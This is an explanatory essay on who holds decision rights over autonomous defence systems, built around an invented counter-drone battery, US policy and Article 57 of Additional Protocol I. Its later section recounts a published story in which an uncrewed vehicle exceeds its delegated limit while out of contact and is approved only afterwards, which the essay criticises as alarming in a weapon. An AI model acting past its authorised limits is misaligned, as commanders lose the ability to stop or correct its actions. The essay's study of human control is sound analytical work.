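# Legal and human decision rights in the design of autonomous defence systems

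## What decision rights are and how an autonomous defence system works

An autonomous defence system is a combination of sensors, software and weapons that can find, select and attack targets after people have switched it on. Armed forces want such systems chiefly to defend against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time, such as missiles closing on a ship or drones approaching an airfield. Armies had to settle who may decide what long before they had computers, and automating this work raises the question again. A decision right is the recognised authority of a person or office to make a particular decision and have it carried out. In an air-defence unit, one officer may have the right to declare an aircraft hostile, another to open fire, and an operator at a screen to call off a shot.

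By this definition, software holds no decision rights. It performs tasks under a right that belongs to a person or office, within the limits that person or office has set. This arrangement can fail unnoticed, because an officer may keep formal authority (the right to decide as stated in law, orders or contracts) while real authority (effective control over the outcome) shifts towards whoever has the information. Following a single engagement from start to finish is the easiest way to find where this can happen.

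### One engagement, step by step

In an invented example, a counter-drone battery guards an airbase. It detects attacking drones 8 km out and must hit them before they come within 2 km of the base. The drones fly at 50 metres per second, so they cross the 6 km in between in 6,000 ÷ 50 = 120 seconds. Every step from detection to impact, including the interceptor's flight, has to fit into those two minutes.

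The first step is detection, in which a radar or camera picks out something that differs from birds, rain and ground clutter. A person chooses the sensitivity setting, although people rarely think of detection as a decision. A higher setting catches more small drones but also shows the operator more false detections, such as geese.

Tracking joins successive detections into a path with a speed and a heading. If the radar updates once a second, each drone moves 50 metres between updates, and the software can confuse one track with another when several drones fly close together. This matters because an operator's permission to fire applies to a track on a screen, and the system relies on that track to determine which object the permission covers.

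Next, a person or the system has to identify the object, which might be a hostile drone, one of the base's own drones or a light aircraft that has strayed. Software can compare its shape, motion and radio signals with stored examples and offer a best guess. Target selection, which people often confuse with identification, is the separate step of marking the object for attack. A drone that the battery has correctly identified as hostile may still be a bad target while it is over a village.

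The next step is permission, governed by rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and how forces may use force. A person can give permission for each target as it appears. A commander can also give it in advance, with limits on the type of target, the area, the time and the level of harm. Within these delegation limits, the system may act without a new human decision, so the commander has made the decision about a particular drone before anyone knew it existed.

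At the firing step, software can choose when to launch the interceptor and steer it in its last seconds. Damage assessment then establishes whether the shot worked and what else it hit. If the software concludes that the interceptor missed and launches another, the engagement has gone back to target selection. Whether a person takes any part in this second round depends on how the unit set up the first.

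These steps can require several people. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, counts three to six people behind a strike by one small piloted drone in the Russia-Ukraine war: a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software for recognising targets and assisting navigation is already routine in Ukraine, but it does only part of the crew's work. If a battery had 120 seconds and perhaps a dozen drones arrived together, it would struggle to have that many people handle each one.

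### What makes a system autonomous

Much of the debate borrows its categories from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected. Academic writers tend to speak of a human "on the loop" or "in the loop" instead. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal forum Just Security, roughly matches these terms to the operator-supervised and semi-autonomous categories, respectively.

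Whether a system is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the targets, and little on how much the software does. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous system to acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, so long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The illustrative battery could therefore automate nearly every step and remain semi-autonomous, provided that an operator selects each drone or group of drones. Without that selection, the battery would be autonomous, even if an operator were ready to stop it.

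Much then depends on what counts as a group. The department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank or aircraft does not qualify. So an operator at the illustrative battery who selects the drones now approaching from the north has selected a group, but one who clears the battery to attack any drone of a given model has not. Some cases are less clear. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm sets out to strike a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The Pentagon has not specified whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one as members of the group that a person once selected.

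Engineering alone also cannot settle which systems count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in use since the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters. Just Security regards it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which seems right because no person selects the individual radar. The Harpy is also a fairly simple machine, so autonomy in this sense need not be a product of recent AI.

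The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, are the opposite case. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a potential target, an operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. If that account is accurate, design and operating procedure together make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The department's rules also rely on procedure, classing some homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the targets a person chose.

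A change of orders can therefore move a weapon from one category to another without any change to its hardware, and outsiders may be unable to tell which category applied on a given day. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data link to its operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had operated autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

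International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, although the encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines the term much as the Pentagon does. Some apparent disputes of fact arise because sources use different definitions. CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, by which it means a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets, so the Harpy can meet it without contradicting CSIS's claim.

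Decision-support systems are software that ranks, recommends or plans while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces their use by armed forces to the 1970s, when they took the form of elaborate decision trees. Current versions learn from data. They identify vehicles in sensor feeds, combine intelligence from many sources, draft briefings and rank courses of action. Because these systems do not fire weapons, they raise different concerns from those about weapons, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

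Little separates decision support from an autonomous weapon. In the illustrative battery, a screen that lists incoming drones by threat is decision support. If the list is connected to the launcher so that the top entry triggers a shot, the same software becomes part of an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any software that can select and engage targets in this way, whether it sits in a munition or commands one from elsewhere. There is a good case for this, because a definition limited to munitions would miss software that selects targets from outside them. The CSIS definition would still exclude software that only recommends targets, even if people rarely reject its recommendations.

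### Authority, responsibility and accountability

People often use authority, responsibility and accountability interchangeably, which confuses arguments about autonomous weapons. Authority is the right to decide. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly. Accountability is the obligation to explain afterwards what happened and bear the consequences. In the airbase example, the base commander might have the authority to set the battery's delegation limits, while the operator on shift is responsible for watching it and stopping a bad engagement. If the battery shoots down a light aircraft, both may have to answer for it, and so may people who were nowhere near the base, such as the officer who approved the software.

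US policy places all three with people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective, which leaves no obvious room for software in the chain. The US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

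Technical permission to act is different from legal authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, which covers AI agents in general and counts autonomous weapons among them, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act. The protocols cannot establish under what legal authority it acted, whether anyone had validly granted that authority, or who bears legal responsibility. For example, a log from the illustrative battery might prove that the launcher received a correctly signed command to fire, but whether the officer who signed it had the right to order that shot depends on the orders in force that night.

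### The three rules of attack

Those orders must comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, which sets three rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm excessive.

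Using AI does not release states or commanders from any of these duties, as Sky News Arabia notes in *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*, an Arabic-language report on a US–Chinese understanding about military AI. Some judgements are easier to hand to software than others. Telling a drone from a light aircraft is a classification problem, and engineers can measure the software's error rate. Deciding whether falling wreckage would do excessive harm in the village below is harder to hand over because it requires weighing civilian harm against military gain, and sensors cannot measure how the two compare.

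### Governance-first and AI-centred designs

Designs for autonomous defence systems range from governance-first to AI-centred. In a governance-first design, designers fix human authority, legal limits and records first, and the AI works within them. In an AI-centred design, the AI model is the main decision component, and people monitor it or intervene by exception.

The proposal by Blycha and colleagues is near the governance-first end. Their architecture registers each AI system as a legal object, ties it to one or more identified legal persons, and checks its actions at runtime against legal instruments written in a form that software can evaluate. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) addresses a different concern, that a person "in the loop" has little control if an outside supplier determines the options, refusals and defaults they see.

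CSIS argues that AI "should be at the core" of the software that directs unmanned forces, because human operators cannot keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions. It also calls for systematic evaluation around that core, so it is not proposing to remove oversight. NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, whereas humans initiate actions now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice.

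A governance-first system can be autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because the categories of autonomy describe who selects the target, while the design range describes what keeps that selection within bounds. Suppose the commander of the illustrative battery authorises it to engage small drones inside the 8 km ring until dawn, and an authorisation gate, a component outside the AI model, blocks any launch that the order does not cover. The battery is autonomous because it may then fire without further human approval, but its design is still governance-first. An AI-centred version might give the model the whole air picture, let it choose targets and interceptors freely, and give an operator a stop button.

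Most real systems lie somewhere between the ends, and US practice gives a partial picture of the mix. The Pentagon declared in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, while a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI remained in place. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects, several of them at an early stage, are too few to show where the typical system falls.

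Counter-drone policy is mixed in the same way. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, summarised by ExecutiveGov in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, urges the department to approve counter-drone systems faster. It also counts a delivery as successful only if operators have the personnel, policies, permissions and training to use the system lawfully and safely. Delivering a battery with a working radar to the illustrative airbase would not meet this standard if nobody was entitled to order a launch.

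## How decisions are divided between commanders, operators and machines

A force may leave a decision unassigned, as when nobody at a base has the right to order a launch. More often, several people have some claim to the decision, and the force has to choose among them. Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, treat this choice as a variable that a force can set differently for different kinds of work. In their account, people may recognise a decision right because of law, regulation, practice, role, merit or force of personality.

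The allocation of decision rights can range from complete centralisation, where one person holds every right, to complete decentralisation, where everyone has an equal say in every decision. Very small groups sometimes work at either extreme, but large military forces do not. Alberts and Hayes also consider who interacts with whom and who receives which information, but they regard the allocation of decision rights as more fundamental because it strongly influences both.

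How far a force should spread its decision rights depends on the problem. Slow-changing, familiar problems suit central decisions, because headquarters can plan in advance who will need what information. Fast-changing problems are better decided by people close to events, if they are well informed. Forces can misjudge which kind of problem they face. In the late 1930s the French believed they understood how Germany would attack and relied on the Maginot Line, but then met the Blitzkrieg. A drone raid on the illustrative airbase changes by the second, which favours decisions at the battery, but a crew that sees only its own radar may not know that a rescue helicopter is due, which favours decisions higher up. Alberts and Vassiliou point to case studies in which complex missions needed a suitable approach to command, but that is too general to show how much authority a battery should have.

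The written allocation of decisions may also differ from the one in use. In most modern forces, junior commanders react to an ambush at once and inform headquarters afterwards. If their reaction goes beyond the plan, they have changed who decides, even though the written orders remain the same.

### Mission command

Many Western forces deliberately allow this kind of initiative through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and leaves the method to a subordinate. An earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*, describes it as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. In a 2019 essay for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Mark McCallum traces the idea to the Prussian army's response to its defeat by Napoleon.

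Alberts and Hayes argue that a statement of intent must include a position on risk to be meaningful, unless shared training and doctrine already supply one. The illustrative crew cannot tell from "Protect the base" alone whether to fire when the wreckage would land on the village. An autonomous system's delegation limits have to state the position on risk, because software lacks the training and doctrine that a crew could otherwise rely on.

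Mission command also depends on trust, and McCallum argues that trust between soldiers rests on recruitment standards, qualifications and regular tests. These make subordinates' behaviour predictable, so commanders accept liability for events they did not direct. A machine that learns would need equivalents, such as approved training data and repeat tests as it keeps learning or its surroundings change. McCallum finds no existing office in the Australian forces that could do this work, because engineers are responsible for the aircraft and operational staff for the aircrew, and a learning machine does not clearly belong to either group.

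### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how someone can hold the right to decide and still have little influence on the outcome. A superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike at first, some of which are bad enough that neither would pick at random. Both can investigate, and the superior has probability E of learning what every project would yield, while the subordinate has probability e. The superior has formal authority throughout and may overrule any proposal.

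An informed superior picks the best project, whatever the subordinate recommends. With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate is informed. The subordinate then proposes a favourite and the superior, having no better alternative, approves it, so the subordinate has real authority. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

Suppose the battery's software always produces a recommendation, so e = 1. The operator has independent knowledge of the target in 20% of cases, perhaps from a camera or a call from a patrol, so E = 0.2. The software's recommendation then determines (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 80% of engagements, even if the operator formally approves every one. The operator decides the other 20%, including cases where the operator and the software agree. A second camera that raised E to 0.5 would cut the software's share to 50%, with no change to the operator's orders.

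The model also gives a reason why operators might stop looking. Let B be the value to the superior of the best choice, and let α be the fraction of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before counting the cost of investigating, the superior expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Each unit increase in E therefore brings a gain of (1 − αe)B. Suppose α is 0.95. If the software has an answer half the time (e = 0.5), the operator's own knowledge is worth (1 − 0.475)B, or 0.525B. If the software always has an answer (e = 1), that knowledge is worth 0.05B, about a tenth as much. So better software makes checking less worthwhile, even for an operator who is neither lazy nor over-trusting.

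This result assumes that a bad choice does no harm. Shooting down a light aircraft does great harm, so let L be the harm from a wrong shot. Approving without knowledge then yields αB − (1 − α)L, which is positive only if L is less than α/(1 − α) times B. If α is 0.95, an operator who thinks a wrong shot would do more than 19 times as much harm as a right shot does good should hold fire whenever independent knowledge is lacking. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case, in which some projects would do harm and an uninformed superior can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate has shown that it is not one of them. Formal authority is therefore worth more when refusal is a realistic option. At the battery it may not be, because an unengaged drone might hit a fuel store.

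Two further results are relevant to air defence. A superior with many subordinates divides attention among them and so learns less about each proposal. A superior also investigates less before approving when the deadline is shorter, and one who trusts the subordinate enough approves without investigating at all. A dozen drones arriving together would both divide a commander's attention and shorten the time available to decide.

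In the company model, one advantage of delegation is that subordinates investigate harder when nobody can overrule them. This does not apply to machines, so the case for delegating to software has to rest on speed or accuracy. The advantage may still apply between people, since an operator whose battery commander overrules every call has little reason to study the radar picture closely. Software also has no private interest in the decision, so if its recommendations differ from what a well-informed commander would choose, the cause lies in its training data, its design or the thresholds that people set.

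Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the action later, but at a loss. The superior intervenes only when the expected loss from continuing is greater than the loss from stopping. An operator-supervised system works in much the same way. At the illustrative battery, aborting an interceptor in flight wastes it and may give up the last chance to hit the drone, and after impact the operator can no longer abort. The operator's power to stop an engagement therefore shrinks as it proceeds.

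### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale for describing how work is divided between person and machine in 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

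The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most for weapons because it determines what happens when an operator does not respond. An operator who is distracted for 30 seconds prevents a launch at level 5 but permits one at level 6. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes "on the loop" operators as perhaps having only a time-limited veto, which puts them at about level 6.

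Describing a whole system with a single level of automation can mislead. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In one hypothetical battery, detection, tracking and interceptor guidance are fully automated, but an operator chooses each drone to attack. In another, the crew works the radar by hand and steers each interceptor, but software picks the targets. The first battery is more automated by most overall measures, but a machine chooses what to attack only in the second.

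Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want anyone who calls a military system autonomous to specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. They would give software more latitude to combine intelligence and classify sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They accept that this takes time, but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement.

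Rating each function separately still has a weakness, because the functions affect one another. If the illustrative battery's software discards every track it rates below 60% likely to be a drone, the operator keeps the full right to select targets but never sees those tracks. Bode makes a related criticism, that focusing on the human at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing data. She also criticises the habit, visible in British military planning, of sorting tasks into those that humans do best and those that machines do best. Handing a task to a machine changes the person's remaining work, often into long periods of monitoring, which people do badly.

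### Who decides what at the battery

A table of decision rights avoids the problem of a single level by treating each decision separately. The table below covers the illustrative battery in a governance-first version, which may fire on its own within limits while an operator watches. The allocation is invented, and a real unit's would follow from its own orders.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who may veto | Who may change the limits | Who must be told |
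|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar sensitivity | Operator | Battery commander | Base commander | Base commander | Next shift |
| Tonight's delegation limits | Battery commander, after legal advice | Base commander | Air-defence headquarters | Base commander, up to headquarters' ceiling | Crew, air traffic control |
| Treating a track as a hostile drone | Software | Base commander, in advance, through a confidence threshold | Operator | Base commander | Air traffic control |
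| Firing at a drone inside the limits | Software | Base commander, in advance | Operator | Base commander | Battery commander |
| Firing again after a miss | Software | Operator, each time | Battery commander | Base commander | Air traffic control |
| Firing at a target outside the limits | Operator | Base commander, each time | Air-defence headquarters | Air-defence headquarters | Air traffic control |
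| Firing while the operator's link is down | Software | Base commander, in advance, or nobody | Nobody | Base commander | Battery commander |
| Ceasing fire | Anyone in the crew | Operator | Nobody | Nobody | Base commander |
| Resuming fire | Battery commander | Base commander | Air-defence headquarters | Base commander | Crew, air traffic control |

The software can only propose actions and holds no decision rights. The operator can veto a shot but cannot widen the limits, so a narrow permission cannot become a broad one under the pressure of a raid. Stopping the system is easier than restarting it because a mistaken halt is usually easier to correct than a mistaken launch, although a halt during a raid can also lead to deaths.

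Alberts and Hayes suggest checking whether a force has filled every role it needs, whether roles overlap or leave gaps, and whether people understand what others expect of them. Here, the gap to look for occurs when the link fails, because nobody can then veto a shot. The base commander therefore has to decide beforehand whether the battery keeps firing or stops while the link is down. If the commander doesn't decide, whoever wrote the software's default setting has in effect made the decision.

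The table records only formal authority. The operator can veto each shot inside the limits, but with E at 0.2 would have independent grounds for doing so in only one case in five. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority. A battery could easily log this, but a low count could mean either that the software was right nearly every time or that the operators had stopped checking. To tell which, the unit would also have to record what the operator knew when approving each shot.

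### Meaningful human command

Many participants in the debate on autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control, which roughly means that a person understands what a weapon is doing and can intervene in time. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this with a standard modelled on mission command. The commander would decide what a mission should achieve and why, and would let the machine decide how to achieve it, within limits.

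Opponents of requiring continuous human supervision give three main reasons. Continuous supervision needs a continuous data link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person at each step loses the speed that justified using the machine. Armed forces also already assign responsibility through command, rather than through one operator's ability to press a stop button. The first reason is hard to dispute where jamming is common, because an enemy could disable a weapon that is allowed to operate only with a working link by jamming that link.

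Hepworth and colleagues accept that one part of mission command, mutual trust, cannot exist with a machine, and they replace it with a commander's confidence in the machine's tested performance. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with each of four other parts, namely shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", two with qualifications, relying largely on a fictional story in which the machine does well. The story illustrates their view but is not evidence that a real machine would perform as well.

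In the story, a commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly concealed one. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, to notify the commander with a recommendation. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% and falls within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it is in a communications dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as mission command working as it should, much as it would between people.

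That may be right for an ambulance, since a wrong guess would probably have led to a few minutes' delay or a breakdown. The same behaviour in a weapon would be alarming, because the vehicle went past its limit when nobody could stop it and received approval only after it had begun to act. If the illustrative battery treated its 8 km ring in the same way, it could lose its link, judge that a target at 9 km threatened the base, and fire a shot that no later message from the commander could undo.

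A deeper difficulty is that a broad intent makes it hard to separate the "what" from the "how". In the evacuation, the destination is the "what" and the route is the "how". In an attack, the target can be either. If the order is to protect the airbase until dawn, every target is a means to that end, so choosing targets becomes part of the "how", which the machine controls. Software with enough freedom might then attack a van outside the fence from which someone seemed to be launching drones. The attack might serve the commander's purpose, but no person would have decided that the van was a target. A human subordinate makes such choices too, but can doubt an order, ask about it and stand trial for carrying it out.

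Hepworth and colleagues can reply that they would delegate only within certified and bounded behaviour. This is a strong reply, but it makes human control depend less on the commander's intent and more on the limits. An earlier version of the idea, from Kate Devitt in 2023, relies even more on limits. It uses advance directives, modelled on those patients write about their medical care, to specify what a system may do in a range of foreseen situations. A commander who listed permitted target types and a fixed area would have made much of the choice that "protect the airbase" leaves open. Human command seems a reasonable standard for routes, timing and sensor use, but for targets it is convincing only if the limits are narrow and still hold when the commander is out of reach.

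### The 2026 US targeting doctrine

The April 2026 revision of the US joint targeting publication, which sets out how US forces determine what to fire at, added a chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter raises the prospect of AI initiating actions while people monitor, which would be a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

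The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon approved it without announcement and has not released it. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders must rely on the passages Bloomberg quoted. In the more cautious passages, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply any. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomy in weapons.

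The Joint Staff said the revision followed a multi-year process and that its key updates were on AI and civilian harm. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service's targeting publication, reissued on 1 May, adopted 50 revised definitions from the joint text and added requirements on civilian harm. The newsletter's summary of that publication does not mention AI.

In the Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg, an official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This describes formal authority, but not how much real authority the software already has. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls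 it. On Aghion and Tirole's account, knowing who approves the strike is not enough to tell the two apart. In the illustration above, the operator approved everything, but the software determined 80% of the outcomes.

A House version of the annual defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover the illustrative battery's ranked list of drones even if an operator chose every target by hand.

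## Human control as a legal standard

Existing law does not plainly forbid the AI-initiated attacks that the revised US targeting doctrine contemplates. No treaty contains a general rule that a person must approve each attack. The closest provision, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that attackers must take.

### What Article 57 requires

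Article 57 places duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm, and choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.

Software cannot owe these duties, because humanitarian law binds states and individuals rather than machines, as ThePrint notes in a Reuters report.

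The article does not specify how many targets one decision may cover. Article 49 of the same treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so shooting down a drone can count as one. If the illustrative battery's whole night of firing is a single attack, the base commander decided upon it at dusk by setting the delegation limits, but if each launch is a separate attack, it is much less clear that anyone decided upon the launch at 3 a.m.

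Practice favours the broader reading. Daily Sabah's *UN, Red Cross demand urgent rules to limit autonomous weapons* notes that some navies already have fully autonomous anti-missile systems on warships. But the broader reading becomes harder to defend as the permission covers more time and a larger area. A commander has verified something about every likely target when clearing the battery for one night over a known stretch of farmland, but very little when clearing it for a month across a whole province.

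Many states take "feasible" precautions to mean those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time. During a two-minute raid by a dozen drones, an operator cannot check each one on camera, so most of the feasible precautions come before the raid. The crew can collect flight plans, work out where wreckage would fall, and close the sector over a village.

A further clause requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent. A camera at the battery might record the navigation lights of a light aircraft without anyone looking at the picture, and a state could argue that nothing had become apparent to anyone. Accepting that argument would give forces a reason to build systems that withhold information from their operators. The argument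 is also hard to reconcile with the article's opening duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

Norway relied on that duty of constant care at the last session of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its delegate argued that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, according to an automatic transcript of one of the meetings (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A judgement made before activation will sometimes be enough, but not always.

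The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, took a similar view at the same meeting. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This seems the best reading of Article 57. It allows one human decision to cover many targets, provided the person could foresee and limit what would happen to them. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but many lawyers regard its main precautions as customary law that binds every state.

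### Human judgement or lawful effects

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, holds that only people should make judgements about life and death. In remarks carried by Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, he argued that machines cannot understand the value of human life or make the complex judgements the law requires. By contrast, Israel's delegate told the expert group that the rules should focus on the lawful outcome rather than the process that leads to it, and that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use. Israel still expects people to exercise judgement through design, operating parameters and mission planning.

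In the battery example, the two positions mostly agree. The targets are hostile drones, and the main danger to civilians is falling wreckage, which the base commander can assess at dusk. If 400 villagers leave their homes at midnight and gather on a road beneath the line of fire, the delegation limits stay the same, but the commander's estimate of civilian harm is out of date.

A standard concerned only with effects is hard to apply to this case. Proportionality depends on expected harm, so a shot can be unlawful even if the wreckage misses everyone, and lawful even if it kills someone nobody could have expected to be there. Someone has to form that expectation before the shot. Israel could reply that the commander did so at dusk, which is a fair answer until the villagers move. After that, either a person has to look again or the limits must already include a condition that the battery can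 detect for itself, such as holding fire when there are people on the road.

The two positions differ more sharply on weapons that target people. Suppose the same base also has fence-mounted guns that fire at anyone carrying a weapon. A hostile drone usually stays hostile, but a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains legal protection within seconds, and a farmer out shooting geese is protected from the start. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concludes that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations.

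If the guns made fewer mistakes than human sentries, a standard based on effects would permit them and might even favour them, but Türk would still ban them. Showing that they make fewer mistakes would be harder than testing a battery against hundreds of drones, because engineers cannot stage all the ways frightened or injured people surrender. The case against the fence guns therefore does not depend on the principle that only people may decide, which would settle the matter only for a future gun shown to make fewer mistakes than a sentry.

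The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It proposes the second limit because other objects can lose their military character. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Under this rule, the battery could still fire at attack drones, but it could not autonomously target a van used to launch one, because the van is a military objective only through its use.

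### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, called for such control over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that most people object to a machine applying force with no human control. They added that a person who presses the fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense.

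Campaigners agreed more easily on the phrase "meaningful human control" than on its meaning. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered an account in 2018 in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The two Delft philosophers adapted this theory into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

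A system satisfies tracking if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For a weapon, these reasons include military necessity, distinction and proportionality. A designer would have to list the reasons for firing and for holding fire, make sure the system can detect the facts behind each, and test whether changing one fact changes what the system does. At the battery, the test team could fly the same drone on two similar runs, one over empty fields and one over the village. If the commander would fire only over the fields, but the battery and its operator together fire both times, the system fails tracking.

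Proportionality is the hardest reason to build into a system. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) observe that system architectures rarely include safeguards for it, and they doubt that such safeguards are technically possible. A designer can avoid part of the problem by expressing the commander's judgement in a form that software can check, such as a map of sectors where the battery must hold fire. The map works only while people stay roughly where the commander expected them to be.

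Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The requirement is not met if different people each meet only part of it. Suppose the battery mistakes one light aircraft in 500 for a drone. An engineer may know this error rate but not that a flying club operates beside the base. The base commander may know about the club and accept responsibility for the battery without knowing the error rate.

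To prevent this, a designer would have to describe error rates and untested conditions in terms an officer can use, and check that the officer has understood them. The software would also need to behave simply enough for such a description to be accurate. Whether a court could convict the officer is a separate question of liability.

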